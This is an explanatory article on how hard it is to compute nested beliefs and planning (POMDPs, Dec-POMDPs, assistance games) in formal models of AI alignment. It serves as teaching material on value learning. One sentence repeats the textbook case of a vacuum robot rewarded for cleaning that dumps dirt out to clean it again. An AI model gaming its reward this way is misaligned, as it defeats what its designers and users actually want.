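# The Computational Complexity of Recursive Theory of Mind in Models of AI Alignment

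## What are nested beliefs and complexity classes, and why do they matter for value learning?

Theory of mind means attributing beliefs, goals and plans to another agent to predict or interpret its behavior. It becomes recursive when each agent's model of the other includes the other's model of it. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) trace early computer models of such reasoning ("I believe that you believe that I believe...") to the 1980s and early 1990s.

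In several formal models of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act on what people want, a human chooses her actions partly by considering what an AI assistant will conclude from them, and the assistant interprets her actions knowing that she does so. Researchers have used computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory a task requires grows with the size of the task, to work out how much of this mutual reasoning a machine could carry out. The answer matters because an assistant that cannot do the full calculation has to work from a simplified picture of the person, which will sometimes be wrong about what she wants.

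### From a reach to a hint

A woman sits at a kitchen table with an empty cup and a dirty plate, and she reaches for the cup. A household robot, the assistant in this example, has to decide whether to fetch the coffee pot or run water in the sink.

At nesting level 0, the robot could extrapolate the movement of her arm as it would that of a swinging door, without supposing any mind behind it. At level 1, the robot attributes a goal and a belief to her, such as "she wants more coffee, and she thinks there is some left." At level 2, the robot's model of her includes her model of the robot, as in "she thinks I fetch whatever goes with the thing she touches." The robot she imagines is still a simple device with no beliefs about her. At level 3, the robot she imagines has beliefs about her too, as in "she expects me to read her action as a hint" about what she wants. The nesting level is the number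 of models stacked inside one another, and level 3 has three: the robot's model of the woman, her model of the robot, and that inner robot's model of her.

The nesting can continue past three levels. She may expect the robot to notice that the hint is deliberate, and the robot may take that expectation into account. Some theories, such as the level-k models of behavioural economics, limit the nesting to a fixed depth, while others let it continue indefinitely.

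### Acting on a belief

We need a precise description of a task before we can ask how hard it is to compute. The simplest is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which one agent acts step by step in a world it can see completely. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a table with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

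The robot in the kitchen cannot see what the woman wants, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an imperfect signal of the state after each step. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* defines a policy for a POMDP as a rule that covers every sequence of signals the agent might receive. The agent can summarize a sequence as a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. Any POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are these belief states, so the agent is planning over its own beliefs, and there may be a great many of them.

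The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, under which the new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the observed action given that goal. Suppose that before the woman reaches for the cup, the robot assigns 0.6 to "she wants a refill" and 0.4 to "she is clearing the table". Suppose also that a woman who wants a refill reaches for the cup first nine times in ten, while one who is clearing the table does so three times in ten, since she usually starts with the plate. After the reach, the refill has a weight of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and clearing has a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.66, gives probabilities of about 0.82 for the refill and 0.18 for clearing.

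The result depends on the 0.9 and the 0.3, which are the robot's model of the woman. Suppose she knows the robot is watching and, when she is clearing up, takes care to grab the plate first because reaching for the cup would mislead it. The 0.3 then falls to, say, 0.05, and the same reach for the cup now raises the probability that she wants a refill to 0.54 / 0.56, or 0.96.

### Learning what people want

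In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of having the goal written in by hand. Hand-written goals go wrong in ways their designers miss. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum-cleaning robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

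Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technical route to value learning, infers a reward from behaviour that is assumed to maximise it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using it for value learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could come to want coffee itself, which designers can fix by having the robot maximise the human's reward on her behalf. The deeper flaw is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. A person making coffee quickly teaches the robot little, but one who wanted to teach would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heat.

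*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) names the two ways of behaving. A literal human pursues her objective directly, while a pedagogic human chooses her actions to teach the objective to a robot that takes her to be literal. A literal robot assumes a literal human, and a pragmatic assistant (the paper's term is "pedagogic robot") assumes a pedagogic one. In the count used above, the literal robot reasons at level 1, the pedagogic human at level 2 and the pragmatic assistant at level 3. The two Bayes updates in the kitchen were a literal and a pragmatic reading of the same reach. If the woman wasn't paying attention to the robot, the pragmatic assistant's 96% is overconfident.

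Teaching also brings out the difference between a best response and a joint optimum, which much of the complexity theory depends on. A best response is the policy that does best when the other agent's policy is fixed, while a joint optimum is the pair of policies that does best when both are chosen together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

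Suppose θ = 0.48, which means the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If the human acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.04 on her own turn, but the robot would have concluded that she was nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, bringing the total to 51.

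In the first version, the robot's choice of 90 staples is the best response to a human who always acts as if alone, and inverse reinforcement learning finds it. The loss comes from the human's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such expert behaviour is, in general, not part of any joint optimum. They study the joint problem as an assistance game, a cooperative game in which the human knows the reward and the assistant must infer it.

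Finding a best response and finding a joint optimum are different computational problems. In the first, the human's policy is fixed, so she is part of the robot's environment and only the robot has to plan. The second requires searching over pairs of policies, one for the human and one for the robot. A complexity result for one problem does not automatically apply to the other, although informal discussions of alignment often conflate them.

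### What a solver has to do

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. Planning calls for a policy, so theorists set a threshold K and ask whether some policy earns an expected reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. Problems are grouped into classes by how much time or memory a solver needs as the question's written description gets longer.

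For a problem in P, a solver can always finish in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Doubling the input's length then multiplies that limit by a constant.

If a problem is in NP, a solver can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may have no quick way to find one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a candidate group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair. Nobody knows a method of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

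A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though solving it may take a very long time. One example is deciding whether the first player in a board game can force a win within a set number of moves. The solver has to find a move that works against every reply, then a further move for each of those replies, and so on. It can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little memory even though the number of lines grows rapidly with the number of moves. Planning under uncertainty is similar, except that the plan must account for every signal the world might produce instead of every reply an opponent might make.

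EXP is the class of problems that a solver can settle in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for an input of length n. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A solver can check a proposed solution to a NEXP problem in exponential time, and the solution may itself be exponentially longer than the question. Bernstein and colleagues use a tiling puzzle of this kind. The task is to decide whether a square board can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side. Only the board's side length is given, in binary. A side length of one million takes twenty binary digits to write, but the solution is a list of a trillion tiles.

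Undecidable problems fall outside all these classes because no procedure halts with the right answer on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running.

### What mathematicians have proved, and what they believe

Each of the classes contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

Mathematicians have proved that P ≠ EXP, so at least one of NP, PSPACE and EXP must be strictly larger than the class before it, but nobody has proved which. It also follows that P ≠ NEXP, so the hardest problems in NEXP certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm. This is very widely believed of the hardest problems in PSPACE too, but it is unproven because P, NP and PSPACE could in principle all be the same class. P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP are also strongly believed but unproven, and the claim that the hardest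 NEXP problems need more than exponential time depends on assuming EXP ≠ NEXP.

AI systems have been settling old questions in this field quickly, but P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two classes differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that they differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes him as feeling that a proof "is not far".

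3-SAT is the standard NP problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. According to the exponential time hypothesis, which was long believed, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic followed with its own. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm still grows with n, but a little more slowly than n itself. The result does not separate or merge any of the classes above, and it does not improve the known algorithms for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. But "believed to need exponential time" now has to be read loosely, as "believed to need more than polynomial time, with nothing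 much better than exponential known". Any lower bound that rests on the hypothesis has lost that support, though it may still be true.

### Reductions, approximations and the worst case

Complexity theorists compare problems by reduction. Problem A reduces to problem B if a quick procedure turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A solver for B can then also solve A, so B is at least as hard as A, ignoring the time the conversion takes. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, which sets a lower bound on its difficulty. Membership in the class sets an upper bound. A problem that is both hard for a class and in the class is called complete for it, as in "PSPACE-complete" and "NEXP-complete".

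Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search for a joint optimum in their game to solving a POMDP. This shows that the game is no harder than the resulting POMDP. Proving that the game is as hard as POMDPs in general would require a reduction in the other direction, from POMDPs to the game.

Modelling another agent can be computationally hard even without nested beliefs. Albrecht and Stone mention the task of learning another agent's behaviour as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. This task is NP-complete, even when an approximate answer is enough.

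When finding the best policy is too hard, one can instead accept a policy whose reward falls within a stated margin of the best. Whether this helps depends on the problem and the margin. Some problems become easy with a small margin, while others remain as hard as the exact version. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, which implies that a large family of optimisation problems is hard to approximate. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, explains that for these problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the optimum than one of the main existing methods does. A proof that exact planning is hard therefore doesn't establish whether approximate planning is also hard, which has to be studied separately.

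All the classes above describe the worst case. If a problem is NEXP-complete, every algorithm for it will be slow on some instances, but those instances may never come up in practice. Reductions tend to produce unusual instances. The proof by Bernstein and colleagues, for example, turns tiling puzzles into planning problems for two agents, and planning problems in a kitchen need not have that structure. Similarly, Fortnow thinks P ≠ NP could be true while practical solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

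The new 3-SAT algorithm, by contrast, does better in theory than in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version that attains the original paper's main bound searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

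A worst-case theorem is thus weak evidence about any particular household robot, but strong evidence against a promise that one general method will find the best plan quickly in every case. Anyone who expects ordinary cases to be easy still has to identify what makes them easy. Upper bounds also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how one measures the input. Planning in an MDP is in P when the input is a full table of states, but a kitchen described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and every further fact doubles the number.

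## How hard is planning for one agent that cannot see the whole state?

An agent that sees the whole state can plan backwards. It finds the best action for every state at the last step, uses the resulting values to find the best action for every state one step earlier, and continues to the start. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) estimates that this takes roughly 100⁴ operations, or a hundred million, if there are at most 100 states, 100 actions and 100 steps. An agent with an imperfect view does not know which state it is in, so its best action may depend on everything it has done and seen. With two actions and two observations, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, histories of 100 steps.

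Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is P-complete for fully observed MDPs and PSPACE-complete for finite-horizon POMDPs. The upper bound for POMDPs uses the same memory-saving search as the board game. This search needs only polynomial memory if the horizon is written in unary, where a thousand-step horizon takes a thousand symbols of input. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that they know of no result that settles the complexity when the horizon is written in binary.

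### Choices, coin flips and quantifiers

The lower bound comes from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Here is a small one:

There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z) true.

This formula is true because we can set x to true and, after seeing y, give z the same value as y. The formula would be false if z came before y, because no single value of z can match both values of y.

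A formula like this can become a POMDP. A random draw first selects one of the three bracketed clauses, and the agent does not see which. The process then goes through the variables in order. The agent chooses true or false for each "there is" variable, while a coin flip that the agent sees sets each "for every" variable. At the end, the agent earns 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 otherwise. The state only needs to record the hidden clause, the current position in the formula, the last coin flip and whether the clause is already true, so the POMDP is not much larger than the formula.

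If the formula is true, the agent has a policy that makes every clause true however the coins land, and its expected reward is exactly 1. If the formula is false, every policy leaves some clause false after some sequence of flips. That clause may be the hidden one, so the expected reward is below 1. In the version where z comes before y, the best policy leaves one clause in three false half the time, so its expected reward is 5/6. An algorithm that decides whether some policy has an expected reward of at least 1 therefore also decides whether the formula is true.

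The problem is hard because the agent can't see the clause. If it could, it would only have to make that clause true, and the problem would be an ordinary MDP. Since it can't, its choices have to work for all the clauses at once, and it has to remember earlier coin flips to make those choices.

An agent that receives no observations has an easier problem in the worst case. It can only commit to a fixed sequence of actions, which is short enough to write down and check, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that this variant is NP-complete. With observations, the best policy may be unmanageably large. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation in advance. So a developer probably can't avoid the problem by planning for years and then installing a compact,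 fast policy in the robot.

### Horizons without end

When the horizon is infinite, planners usually multiply rewards by a discount factor at each step so that the total stays finite. The threshold question is then whether a given POMDP has a policy worth at least a given number K. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reports that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this question undecidable. The proof builds on probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of symbols and move at random among finitely many states. No procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether some string brings it to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. An agent with no observations faces the same question, with actions in place of symbols.

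An algorithm can still approximate the value of a discounted POMDP to any desired precision. Suppose that each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Everything the agent earns after the first T steps is then worth at most 20 × 0.95ᵀ, which is less than 0.01 when T is 149. The best value for the 149-step problem is therefore within 0.01 of the infinite-horizon value, and longer horizons reduce the error further. If the true value is above or below K, this method eventually shows which. It runs forever only when the value is exactly K, so the undecidability comes only from exact ties. These ties matter little to a robot's designer. The bigger obstacle is that the 149-step problem belongs to the PSPACE-hard family of finite-horizon problems.

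Cutting off the horizon does not work without discounting, because the events that matter may be arbitrarily far away. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that, even when a POMDP agent only has to reach a goal state eventually, it is undecidable whether the agent can push its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. The problem remains undecidable even if either answer is accepted in borderline cases. Whether some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1 is decidable, but this problem is EXP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. For more complicated goals over infinite runs, it is undecidable too. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) recovers exact algorithms for two classes of POMDPs by requiring that the agent almost surely learns the full current state at some point.

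### Settling for less than the best plan

In the reduction from formulas, a false formula with m clauses and k coin flips may lower the best expected reward by as little as 1/(m × 2ᵏ), which is less than a trillionth when k is 40. Golowich and colleagues point out that the 1987 result therefore shows only that extremely accurate planning is hard. They cite three later papers, including Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for the result that estimating the best value to within a constant error is also PSPACE-hard. In the general case, then, accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't make planning easy.

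One could instead search only the memoryless policies, a smaller set whose actions depend only on the latest observation. Allen (2015) recounts in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-complete. Golowich and colleagues warn that even the best memoryless policy may be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

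Finite-state controllers are policies with a fixed amount of memory. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied controllers that may also randomise, with discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. Finding the best one is NP-hard and in PSPACE. It is also at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of some given whole numbers add up to no more than a given bound. Nobody knows how many decimal places a close case may need, and nobody has shown that the square-root-sum problem is in NP. Vlassis, Littman and Barber left the approximate version of the controller problem open.

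*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy, meaning one with a short description of any kind, for a finite number of steps is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Just computing the expected reward of one such policy is complete for PP, a class of problems about whether most possible random outcomes are favourable. Restricting planning to small policies makes it easier than PSPACE-complete problems if NP^PP and PSPACE differ, but it still takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP.

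Planners also simplify the uncertainty itself. The QMDP approximation assumes that the agent is uncertain now but will see the full state after its next action. The planner solves the fully observed MDP once, in polynomial time, to find Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. If b(s) is the agent's current probability for state s, the agent picks the action that maximises

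Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

In the kitchen example, the robot believes with probability 0.82 that the woman wants a refill and with probability 0.18 that she is clearing the table. Suppose that the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and that either ends the task. Asking her reduces the total by 1 and gets a truthful answer, while waiting a step reduces it by 0.5 and reveals nothing. Fetching the coffee pot is worth 8.2 − 1.8 = 6.4. QMDP values asking at 10 − 1 = 9 and waiting at 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, because it assumes that the robot will know her goal after one step in either case. So the robot waits, and because its belief hasn't changed by the next step, it waits again. The best plan is to ask, which is worth 9. QMDP never chooses an action for the information it provides, so it works best when the agent will learn what it needs to know whatever it does.

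### Observations that carry information

Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition that hard instances violate and many real problems satisfy. They had noticed that in the simpler of the 1987 reductions, the one that proves NP-hardness, the agent learns nothing at all about the hidden state. Their condition, observability, requires every observation to be at least somewhat informative. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities they imply for the next observation. A POMDP is γ-observable if, for every such pair,

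‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition with γ = 1/2. The condition puts no limit on how the state changes, which is useful because a designer can often install better sensors but can rarely change how the world behaves.

For a γ-observable POMDP with S states, A actions, O observations and horizon H, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in time H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴), where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial for any fixed γ, meaning that the exponent grows roughly with the logarithm of the problem's size. For n = 1,024, the quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while the exponential function 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

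The algorithm relies on old information losing its importance. Suppose one agent starts with the right belief, another starts by treating all states as equally likely, and both update on the same actions and observations. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the two agents' beliefs after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ. A policy can therefore ignore all but the recent past and lose little reward. But the guarantee is far from practical. With two states, two actions, two observations and γ = 1/2, it takes 83 steps for the bound to fall below 0.01, and there are about 10⁵⁰ histories of that length. A simple grid over beliefs would handle this problem with far less computation.

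They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, but it assumed the exponential time hypothesis and lost its support when OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm appeared. A polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would still be surprising because the form of the bound implies that such a planner would solve 3-SAT in time whose exponent grows roughly as the square root of the number of variables, which is much faster than OpenAI's algorithm.

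Sensors can distinguish every pair of states and still have a γ of zero. For example, a camera might show the robot either the cup or the jug at each step, chosen at random, and whether that item is full or empty. Any two of the four possible states give different readings on average. But if "both full" and "both empty" are equally likely, the robot should expect the same readings as if "only the cup is full" and "only the jug is full" were equally likely, so γ is zero. Golowich and colleagues show that planning under the weaker, pairwise condition can take close to exponential time, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis.

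Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition that still allows quasi-polynomial planning. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The camera example is 1/2-decodable because each picture leaves two states possible and the robot can pick one at random. If every observation is compatible with at most m states, the POMDP is 1/m-decodable. One example is an agent that sees everything except which of m goals it should serve. Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable with ρ at least γ²/9. A computer can find the largest ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ is NP-hard.

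The new algorithm does not need old information to fade. If ρ is 1/2, the chance that 20 guesses in a row are all wrong is less than one in a million, so the agent can be nearly certain that at least one recent guess was right, but it does not know which. It therefore keeps a short record of recent events and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, and the planner rounds these probabilities to a grid. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a narrower case, which Dobson and colleagues then generalised. The exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so the method helps little when an observation leaves thousands of states possible.

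### One of several possible environments

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent starts with a probability for each state. Sometimes the possibilities are known but there is no good basis for assigning them probabilities, as when experts disagree about how a system works. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model for this case. One of n POMDPs is the true one throughout, and the agent wants a single policy that does as well as possible in the worst of them. The POMDPs can differ in their rewards alone, so the model also fits an assistant that faces one of n possible human goals and does not want to rely on a prior over them.

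Brice and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is still PSPACE-complete, for both exact and approximate values. The lower bound carries over from ordinary POMDPs, but the upper bound needed a new argument because the agent may now have to randomise. If a robot has one chance to serve either coffee or water and is judged by the worst case, a fixed choice guarantees nothing because it may be wrong. A coin flip is right half the time under either goal. They also give an example with two further actions, neither of them best in any environment, where flipping a coin between them raises the guaranteed value from 0.5 to 0.75. They show that, with n possible goals, a random mixture of at most n deterministic policies is always enough, and that a solver can search through such mixtures without writing the policies out in full. Planning for the worst of n goals is therefore in no higher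 a complexity class than planning for their average.

Planning gets easier if the agent sees the state and is unsure only which of several environments it is in. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a deck that has one card missing. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it guesses the missing card, so it can wait until it has seen the other 51 and win with probability 1. If the deck has a duplicate card instead, the agent can guess the card it has seen most often. With enough looks, its probability of winning gets as close to 1 as it likes but never reaches 1. Deciding whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certain success is PSPACE-complete in this model and takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments. The same question is undecidable for POMDPs, where new uncertainty can enter at every step.

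A planning problem can also include another agent's beliefs without becoming harder than PSPACE. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats an agent whose reward depends on what an observer concludes from its behaviour, like the woman who reaches for the plate to avoid misleading the robot. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule and evaluating the reward takes only polynomial memory, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. The observer follows a fixed rule, so the planner can treat the observer's belief as part of the environment.

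## How hard is planning for two agents that share a goal but see different things?

When both agents' policies are open to choice and each agent sees only part of what happens, the planning problem is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In the two-agent version that Bernstein and colleagues define, each agent has its own actions and private observations. One table gives the probability of each next state for every pair of actions, and another gives the probability of each pair of observations. Both agents receive the same rewards, totaled up to a fixed horizon. They can agree on any plan in advance, but once they start, neither sees the other's observations. A policy gives an agent an action for every sequence of its own observations. The goal is to find a jointly optimal pair of policies, and the threshold question is whether some pair has an expected total reward of at least K.

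*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) uses the example of two rovers that have to meet as soon as possible but cannot see each other. Suppose each rover can go left, go right or wait, and after each step it sees either clear ground or a rock. With a horizon of 3, a policy has to specify the first action, an action for each of the two possible first observations, and an action for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. That makes seven entries with three options each, so each rover has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies and the pair has about 4.8 million combinations. With a horizon of 4, a policy has fifteen entries, so each rover has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 policies and the pair has about 206 trillion combinations.

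The problem is hard because the rovers can't share what they see, not just because they have so many possible policies. If they had a free and constant radio link, a planner could treat them as one agent with nine joint actions and four joint observations. At horizon 3 that agent has 9²¹ policies, or about 10²⁰, but its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The planner can deal with each history separately, because the best continuation depends only on the belief state at that point. Without the link, the first rover's best action after seeing a rock depends on what the second rover would do after everything it might have seen, and the second rover's best actions depend in the same way on the first rover's policy. The planner therefore has to choose the actions for all histories together.

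One way around this is to fix the second rover's policy, find the first rover's best response, then fix that policy and improve the second, and so on. Each round is a single-agent problem. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, point out that this procedure may stop at a pair of policies that is not the best. Suppose meeting at the northern site is worth 10, meeting at the southern site is worth 6 and missing each other is worth 0. If both rovers plan to go south, neither gains by changing its plan alone.

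### Cross-examining two agents

In 2002 Bernstein and colleagues proved that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. For two agents, the upper bound comes from guessing a pair of policies, each written as a table with one entry per observation history, and then checking them. If the horizon is shorter than the number of states, as they assume, the two tables have at most exponentially many entries. A checker can work out the belief state after every pair of histories and add up the expected rewards in exponential time. Only the upper bound depends on the restriction on the horizon. A solver that tries every pair of policies may need doubly exponential time, because the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories, which is exponential in the horizon.

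The lower-bound proof turns any tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP in which two agents answer questions about a tiling. In outline, the environment draws two squares of the board at random and gives one to each agent, which must name the tile there. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square or an illegal pair for adjacent squares. Rewards are never positive, and the threshold is 0.

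If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand and never lose any reward. If none exists, a single agent who heard both questions could still make up two tiles that fit each other. Two agents who cannot communicate can't do this, because neither knows whether the other was asked about the same square, a neighbouring one or one far away. To be safe, each agent's answer must depend only on its square, and both agents must give the same answer for the same square. Their answers then form one complete tiling. If that tiling breaks a rule anywhere, some pair of questions will reveal it, and the expected reward falls below 0.

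The difficult part is keeping the Dec-POMDP small. A tiling puzzle gives the board's size only in binary, so the environment cannot have a separate state for each square. Instead, it shows each agent the address of a square one binary digit at a time and stores almost none of the digits. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat their addresses digit by digit, while a small automaton checks whether the squares are equal, adjacent or neither. To deter lying, the environment stores one random digit of each address and deducts 1 if the agent repeats it wrongly. Neither agent knows which of its own digits was stored. The agents also can't choose their tiles to suit the comparison, because they name the tiles before it starts. For a board with a side of 2²⁰, the whole exchange takes only 84 steps.

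The result holds even for a Dec-MDP, a Dec-POMDP in which the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. The 2000 version of the paper by Bernstein and colleagues needed three agents to show this. In the two-agent proof, each agent sees the digit that the environment stored from the other agent's address, so it can sometimes tell that the two squares differ. The proof relies only on the cases where that digit matches the corresponding digit of the agent's own address. These cases are enough to test every rule, because adjacent squares always share one coordinate.

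Goldsmith and Mundhenk later simplified the construction in *Competition Adds Complexity*. In their version, the environment secretly selects one of two tests at the start, either the same square twice or two neighbouring squares, and generates the addresses to fit. The agents don't have to repeat anything, and they still can't tell which test they are taking.

Complexity theorists had already studied the same idea, which police use when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1991 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers who cannot talk to each other. With one prover, the verifier can check only claims in PSPACE. Adding a second prover therefore raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP, just as adding a second planning agent does.

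Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, so they provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. For POMDPs, this is believed but not proven. Bernstein and colleagues also conclude that a Dec-POMDP is not just a POMDP "in disguise". An efficient translation from finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs to finite-horizon POMDPs would put every NEXP problem in PSPACE, making PSPACE, EXP and NEXP the same class.

### Approximate plans and endless horizons

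The tiling proof leaves open whether a slightly worse plan would be easier to find. On the board with a side of 2²⁰, agents who follow a tiling with a single bad join lose only about 2⁻⁸⁰ in expected reward, because the environment almost never picks those two squares. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) found complexity bounds that approximation does not lower. Based on that paper, Goldman and Zilberstein list approximate planning as NEXP-complete for both Dec-MDPs and Dec-POMDPs. As with POMDPs, then, accepting an approximate plan doesn't make planning easier in the general case.

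The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable because it includes the infinite-horizon POMDP. Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect turns a POMDP into a Dec-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that comes within any chosen margin of the best value in finite time and memory.

### A coordinator who knows only what both agents know

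Agents often share some of their information. Nayyar and colleagues use this shared part to turn the two-agent problem into a single-agent one. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both agents know. Because the right action may depend on something only one agent has seen, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information the agent might hold.

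In their smallest example, two agents each see one common bit and one private bit and then choose between two actions. An agent can face four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows the common bit, so it only needs to tell each agent how to act on its private bit. There are four such prescriptions per agent and 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the common bit, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

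Over several steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and both agents' private information. Its actions are pairs of prescriptions, and its observations are the information the agents newly share. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this POMDP has the same optimal value as the original problem. The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because each can compute the prescriptions from the shared information and apply its own.

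The method also makes nested beliefs unnecessary. Both agents calculate the same probabilities from their shared information, and each knows the other's prescription, so neither has to model the other's beliefs about its own beliefs. Interactive POMDPs (I-POMDPs), by contrast, represent nested beliefs explicitly.

This is consistent with the NEXP lower bound because the coordinator may have an enormous number of prescriptions to choose from. An agent with A actions and P possible pieces of private information has A^P prescriptions. If the rovers share nothing, each has four possible histories after two observations, and so 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions. After ten observations, it has 1,024 histories and about 10⁴⁸⁸ prescriptions. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of histories. When the private information stays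 small, as in an assistance game where it consists only of the human's goal, the number of prescriptions stays small too.

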